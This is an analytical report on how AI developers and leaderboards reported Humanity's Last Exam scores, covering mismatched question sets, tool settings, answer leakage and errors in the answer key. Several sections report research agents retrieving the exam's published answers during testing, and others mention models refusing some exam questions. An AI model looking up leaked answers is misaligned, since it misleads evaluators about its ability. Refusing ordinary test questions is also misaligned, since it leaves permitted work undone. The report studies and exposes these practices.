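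In Moonshot's test, Grok 4 scored 38.6% on the text-only subset, below the 41.0% that xAI had cited. Blocking Hugging Face could explain the 2.4-point drop. However, 38.6% is also xAI's score for Grok 4 on the full set, and both figures appear in the same footnote. The match could be a coincidence or a copying error. Neither possibility affects the comparison table, where Moonshot used xAI's higher figure.

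The table was less fair to DeepSeek-V3.2, another Chinese model. Hugging Face lists Moonshot's results for it as 20.3% with tools and 19.8% without. The small difference suggests that the setup did not suit the model. Less than a month later, DeepSeek reported 40.8% on the same subset, according to Zoom. The models may not have been identical, because Moonshot's table cites a September release and DeepSeek's score dates from December. Still, a company's test of a rival's model can greatly understate its ability.

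An asterisk in the table marks the scores that Moonshot measured itself. NVIDIA's copy of the table instead defines the asterisk as marking scores taken from the developers' own reports, so anyone relying on that copy would think OpenAI had published the 41.7% score.

### Kimi's Heavy mode

Moonshot's Heavy mode runs eight attempts at once, and the model then reviews them all and writes a final answer. This mode scored 51.0%. The gain over a single attempt was slightly smaller than the gain from giving the model access to Hugging Face.

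NVIDIA's copy of the table compares this with 50.7% for Grok 4 Heavy and 42.0% for GPT-5 Pro. All three systems use parallel computation, so they are suitable to compare. But Moonshot put GPT-5 Pro's score in the text-only section of its table, even though the score came from the full set, as the title of OpenAI's chart in Stark's article shows. Moonshot said in a footnote that it had used OpenAI's official score but didn't mention that the question set was different.

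The mismatch is visible in Moonshot's table, which lists GPT-5 at 41.7% and GPT-5 Pro at 42.0%, a gap of only 0.3 points despite Pro's extra computation. In OpenAI's own tests with tools, GPT-5 Pro scored 6.8 points higher than GPT-5. Adding those 6.8 points to Moonshot's 41.7% for GPT-5 would put GPT-5 Pro at about 48.5% and reduce Kimi's lead from 9 points to 2.5.

The comparison with Grok 4 Heavy uses the same subset. Kimi leads by 0.3 points, or six or seven questions, which is far too few to show which system was better even if the test conditions had been identical. Moonshot blocked Hugging Face, and there is no sign that xAI did. If xAI left the site open, the comparison favoured Grok 4 Heavy.

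## What did outside critics object to, and were they right?

Critics were right that launch comparisons were unequal and that companies left out details readers needed. The charge of selective reporting also fits the record, although intent is hard to show. Independent testers came close to most of the 2025 scores that models achieved without tools, but the main independent leaderboards did not cover the tool-assisted scores that made the headlines. The exam's answer key also contained many errors.

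### Unequal comparisons

Data Phoenix, an AI news site, called OpenAI's February comparison "somewhat unfair" because only Deep Research could search the web and run Python, as OpenAI confirmed in a footnote. Data Phoenix was wrong to add that the table at least showed how much o3 could gain from tools, because the table had no score for o3 without them.

A fair test runs the same agent with search on and off, and two research groups later did this. Han and colleagues found that search roughly tripled the exam score of Perplexity's Sonar Deep Research. Wang and colleagues tested Alibaba's research agent on 149 medical questions, and it scored 15.4% without search and 24.8% with it. The general-purpose model Alibaba built it from scored 12.8%, so search added about 9 points and the extra training about 3.

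Gains of that size support Data Phoenix's objection. OpenAI could fairly reply that it was launching a product that browses the web and customers wanted to know what it could do. That is a good reason to publish the 26.6% score, but not to rank it against models that had no tools.

### Missing detail at Grok 4's launch

The day after xAI's livestream, the programmer and blogger Simon Willison wrote that he could not find the company's own written results. He relied on a TechCrunch report for the scores and could not tell whether they were for Grok 4 or Grok 4 Heavy. He also noted that xAI had published no model card, the document where developers usually describe how they tested a model.

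xAI's written announcement answers his main question, since it gives separate scores for the two systems. He may have missed it, or xAI may have posted it after he looked. But it leaves out other things a reader would need, above all whether xAI blocked sites that held the exam's answers.

TBPN Digest's *Grok 4 launches at the AI frontier* (2025), published the same day, shows the confusion Willison described. It listed Grok 4 at 44.4%, against 26.9% for second place, but the 44.4% was the score of Grok 4 Heavy, with tools and parallel attempts. Grok 4 itself scored 38.6% with tools, which put it in second place by xAI's own figures.

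### Selective reporting

Zoom came closest to making this case specifically about Humanity's Last Exam. It complained that full-set and text-only scores were "often mixed together" and that the official leaderboard focused on models without tools. According to Zoom, ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude all gave the wrong answer when asked for the best score on the exam. Zoom criticised leaderboards more than AI companies, and it had an interest in the matter because its own system had the highest full-set score on its list when it came out in December 2025.

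In January, the University of Sydney (2026) published a broader criticism that developers optimise their models for leaderboards. The scores on the exam's private questions would help to test this, but they are unpublished.

The launches do fit a pattern of selective reporting. OpenAI's launch texts featured scores with tools, Google's usually featured scores without them, and Moonshot counted only text questions. These choices generally helped the company making them, but they also had ordinary reasons. Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking, for example, could not read images.

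There is less evidence of concealment. Google put Gemini 3 Pro's score with tools on its product page, and Moonshot headlined the lower of its two single-attempt scores. The companies mostly disclosed their settings, but often in a footnote or chart rather than beside the claim.

### How the qualifiers got lost

People often left out the test settings when they repeated a score from a launch page. Scale AI's researchers, for example, cited Grok 4 Heavy's 50.7% without saying it was a text-only score.

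League tables made similar mistakes, and some of these affected the rankings:

- AI Stats lists Kimi K2 Thinking at 51% among full-set scores. That was its text-only score with eight parallel attempts. With the image questions counted as wrong, it would be 44.0%, just below Grok 4 Heavy's full-set score.
- There's An AI For That puts Kimi K2.6 first with 54.0% and Claude Opus 4.7 second with 46.9%. Kimi had tools. With tools, Claude scored 54.7% and would have come first.
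- Wizwand's *Expert-level Reasoning on Humanity's Last Exam 2,158 text-only* lists Kimi K2.5 at 50.2%, which is its full-set score. On the text-only subset it scored 51.8%. The scores for Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro also match their full-set results, whereas the leader, ByteDance's Seed 2.0 Pro, has a true text-only score.

Some press coverage was accurate. Scientific American reported Grok 4's scores with and without tools separately, and Axios' *xAI debuts Grok 4, "smartest AI in the world"* (2025) attributed the top-score claim to xAI.

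### What independent testers measured

Scale AI tests models on the full set and Artificial Analysis tests them on the text-only subset, both without tools. The August 2025 and May 2026 versions of Wikipedia's article on the exam reproduce scores for named models from Scale AI's leaderboard. The table compares both testers' scores with the companies' own. Grok 4's score in the full-set column comes from the University of Sydney's article.

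| Model | Company's score | Independent, full set | Artificial Analysis, text-only |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 24.8% | 25.3% | 26.5% |
| Grok 4 | 25.4% | 24.5% | 23.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, mid-2025 | 21.6% | 21.6% | – |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 23.9% (text-only) | – | 22.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 44.4% | 46.4% | – |
| Muse Spark (Meta) | 42.8% | 40.6% | – |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 46.9% | 36.2% | – |

The four 2025 models scored within 2 points of their makers' claims, differences about as large as chance would produce. Gemini 2.5 Pro's score matched Google's claim exactly, but this may not be independent confirmation, because Google took at least one later Gemini score from Scale AI's leaderboard.

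Claude Opus 4.7 is the exception. Its gap of 10.7 points is far too large to be sampling error. Scale AI may have given the model a smaller thinking budget than Anthropic did, or the model may have refused some questions.

None of this checks the scores that models got using tools. Zoom includes those scores, but copies them from the companies' own reports. LLM Stats, another league table, lists results for 74 models, all self-reported. Moonshot did test two rivals with tools, but it was launching a competing model at the time.

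### Models that looked up the answers

Tools also let a model look up the exam's published answers. Han and colleagues tested Perplexity's Sonar Deep Research, which scored about 20 points higher on questions where it had found a copy of the exam than on the rest.

Accuracy on those questions fell when the researchers blocked Hugging Face, which suggests that the copies helped and that the questions weren't just easier.

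The researchers also limited search to pages dated before the exam's release. Scores fell, most clearly for Sonar Deep Research, but stayed well above those without search. Much of the benefit of search therefore seems to have come from legitimate research using material that predated the exam. The date filter relied on page metadata, though, so it may have let in some newer pages.

Wang and colleagues looked for leaked answers beyond Hugging Face. They matched web addresses against known sources of test questions, measured how much of a question's wording each page repeated, and had a DeepSeek model judge whether the page gave away the answer. Their agent correctly answered all 3 questions with leaked answers.

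The agent answered 37 questions correctly. If it would have missed those 3 without the explicit leaks, the leaks added 2 points to its score, half of the study's upper estimate of 4. The true figure could be a little higher, because the detector caught only 83% of leaks when the researchers checked it by hand on another medical test.

Leakage may get worse as a test ages. The same agent could find answers online for nearly a quarter of the questions in MedMCQA, a medical test from 2022. Google's Gemini Deep Research visited pages containing both the question and the answer for 60 of 100 questions from another older test, MedQA, though search raised its score only from 97% to 99%.

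NIST, citing Scale AI's findings, describes internet access during a test as a common cause of "solution contamination". These studies suggest that leakage usually added at most a few points to the 2025 launch scores. But Moonshot's 6.4-point gain with Hugging Face unblocked shows that a persistent agent can benefit more.

### Wrong answers in the exam itself

In July 2025, FutureHouse, which builds AI agents for scientific research, published an audit of the exam's chemistry and biology questions. It estimated that peer-reviewed literature directly contradicted the answers to 29% (±3.7 points) of the text-only questions. According to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong or misleading*, FutureHouse combined human review with AI analysis and released a smaller, vetted set of questions.

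FutureHouse blamed the exam's wrong answers on the way the organisers had built it. Their filter selected questions that models failed. If a contributor supplied a wrong answer, a model that gave the right one would be marked wrong, and the question would pass the filter. Reviewers then had little time to catch the mistake.

Phan and colleagues responded with their own check. Experts disagreed with 15.4% of the answers across the exam and about 18% in biology, chemistry and health. The 18% figure rose to 25% if one dissenting expert was enough to count an answer as disputed. Under that stricter rule, the two sides' estimates are fairly close. A lone dissenter may be mistaken or may be the only reviewer who knows the specialism.

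Wrong reference answers affect comparisons as well as absolute scores. Let *f* be the share of questions with a wrong reference answer, *a* the model's accuracy on the sound questions, and *m* the share of wrong reference answers that it happens to match. Then:

score = (1 − *f*) × *a* + *f* × *m*

If 15.4% of the exam's official answers are wrong, a model that gets 60% of the questions with correct official answers right and matches none of the wrong ones scores 50.8%. A model that gets only 57% right but matches a fifth of the wrong answers scores 51.3% and appears better. The second model might match them because it makes the same mistakes as the question writers, or because it has seen the published answers.

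In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026), from Alibaba and its Qwen AI group, tried to repair the whole exam. Experts reviewed each question, and several models attempted it eight times. Two further teams of experts proposed corrections to the flawed questions, and a final group decided between them. The researchers accepted 668 questions unchanged, revised 1,143 and left 689 as uncertain.

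Many of the 1,143 questions had errors only in the written explanation, which does not count towards a model's score. One question with a wrong answer concerned speculative decoding, a technique in which one model drafts text and another accepts or rejects it. The question asked what share of the draft the second model would accept if both were the same model. The original answer was less than 1, because of small hardware differences, and the team corrected it to exactly 1.

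The team then tested models on both the original and corrected versions of the text-only questions. In the table, "revised questions" are those where the team changed the question or its answer.

| Model | All questions, original | All questions, corrected | Revised questions, original | Revised questions, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 40.4% | 48.2% | 19.0% | 48.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.0% | 46.8% | 20.0% | 50.2% |
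| GPT-5.2 | 33.4% | 43.3% | 14.4% | 52.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 24.9% | 36.4% | 7.9% | 47.5% |

For most models, the overall gain is about 26% of the gain on the revised questions. This implies that the team changed the question or answer in roughly a quarter of the text-only exam, well above the exam makers' 15.4%. Some of these changes only fixed notation, so the two figures measure slightly different things.

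The models ranked in the same order on the whole exam, but the gaps narrowed. Gemini 3 Pro's lead over GPT-5.2 fell from 7.1 points to 4.9. On the revised questions, GPT-5.2 went from 4.6 points behind to 3.6 ahead, although a lead that small on about 560 questions could be due to chance.

The corrected scores may be somewhat too high. The team used models to help find suspect answers, which could favour corrections that match the answers models tend to give. Alibaba also makes Qwen, one of the models tested, but Qwen's gain of 8.2 points was no larger than most.

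The exam's makers have also produced a corrected edition, HLE-Rolling. Scale Labs reports that the September 2026 version follows a year of corrections from internal checks and outside experts, and replaces some easy questions with harder ones from the private pool. The makers want researchers to switch to it once models reach the original exam's "noise ceiling", the point where errors in the answer key keep scores from rising further. If 15.4% of the key's answers are wrong and a model matches none of them, that ceiling is about 85%.

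### Reporting in 2026

The best 2026 reports are much more detailed than those of early 2025. For example, a summary of Anthropic's test methods lists Claude Mythos Preview's scores (56.8% without tools and 64.7% with them), the tools, the judge model and the limit of 3 million tokens. Anthropic blocked known sources of answers and had another Claude model read every transcript. It marked a question wrong if it confirmed that the model had retrieved a leaked answer.

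Other companies still leave out details about tool use. LLM Reference's *HLE With Tools* records that DeepSeek reported 42.7% without tools and 60.0% with them for a 2026 version of V4-Pro, but that the company didn't say which tools it used. The 17.3-point gain is more than twice Anthropic's, so DeepSeek should have explained it in more detail.

Zoom has helped by listing full-set and text-only scores separately and marking systems whose makers mention filtering out leaked answers. On its full-set list, 18 of the 24 systems from 2026 are marked, compared with 11 of the 15 from 2025, so the share has barely changed. The four unmarked systems from 2025 all date from July or earlier, so the larger change came during that year. Zoom's list contains errors, such as dating GPT-5 to December 2025 instead of August.

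The highest scores on the lists from mid-2026 depend heavily on the setting:

| Question set | Tools | Top score | Model | Measured by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full set | Yes | 64.7% | Claude Mythos Preview | Anthropic |
| Text-only | Yes | 55.5% | Kimi K2.6 Thinking | Moonshot |
| Text-only | No | 55.5% | Claude Fable 5 | Artificial Analysis |

The two scores with tools come from Zoom's July 23 list. The top text-only score is lower mainly because Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have no entries on that part of the list. Without tools, the top full-set score on Scale Labs' leaderboard was 54.8% in November, with a margin of 1.9 points.

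Claude Fable 5's score includes answers from an older model, so it needs a qualifier that nobody used in 2025. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that Fable 5 refused 9% of the exam's questions in Artificial Analysis's test, and Claude Opus 4.8 answered them instead. Artificial Analysis includes this fallback in the model's label, but in a league table that shortens the label, Fable 5 will get credit for answers it didn't give.

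By October, Scale Labs had also added a "Humanity's Last Exam (Diamond)" leaderboard, where the top score was 60.6%, plus or minus 3 points. That margin of error implies about 1,000 questions, so the score can't be compared with scores on the original 2,500.
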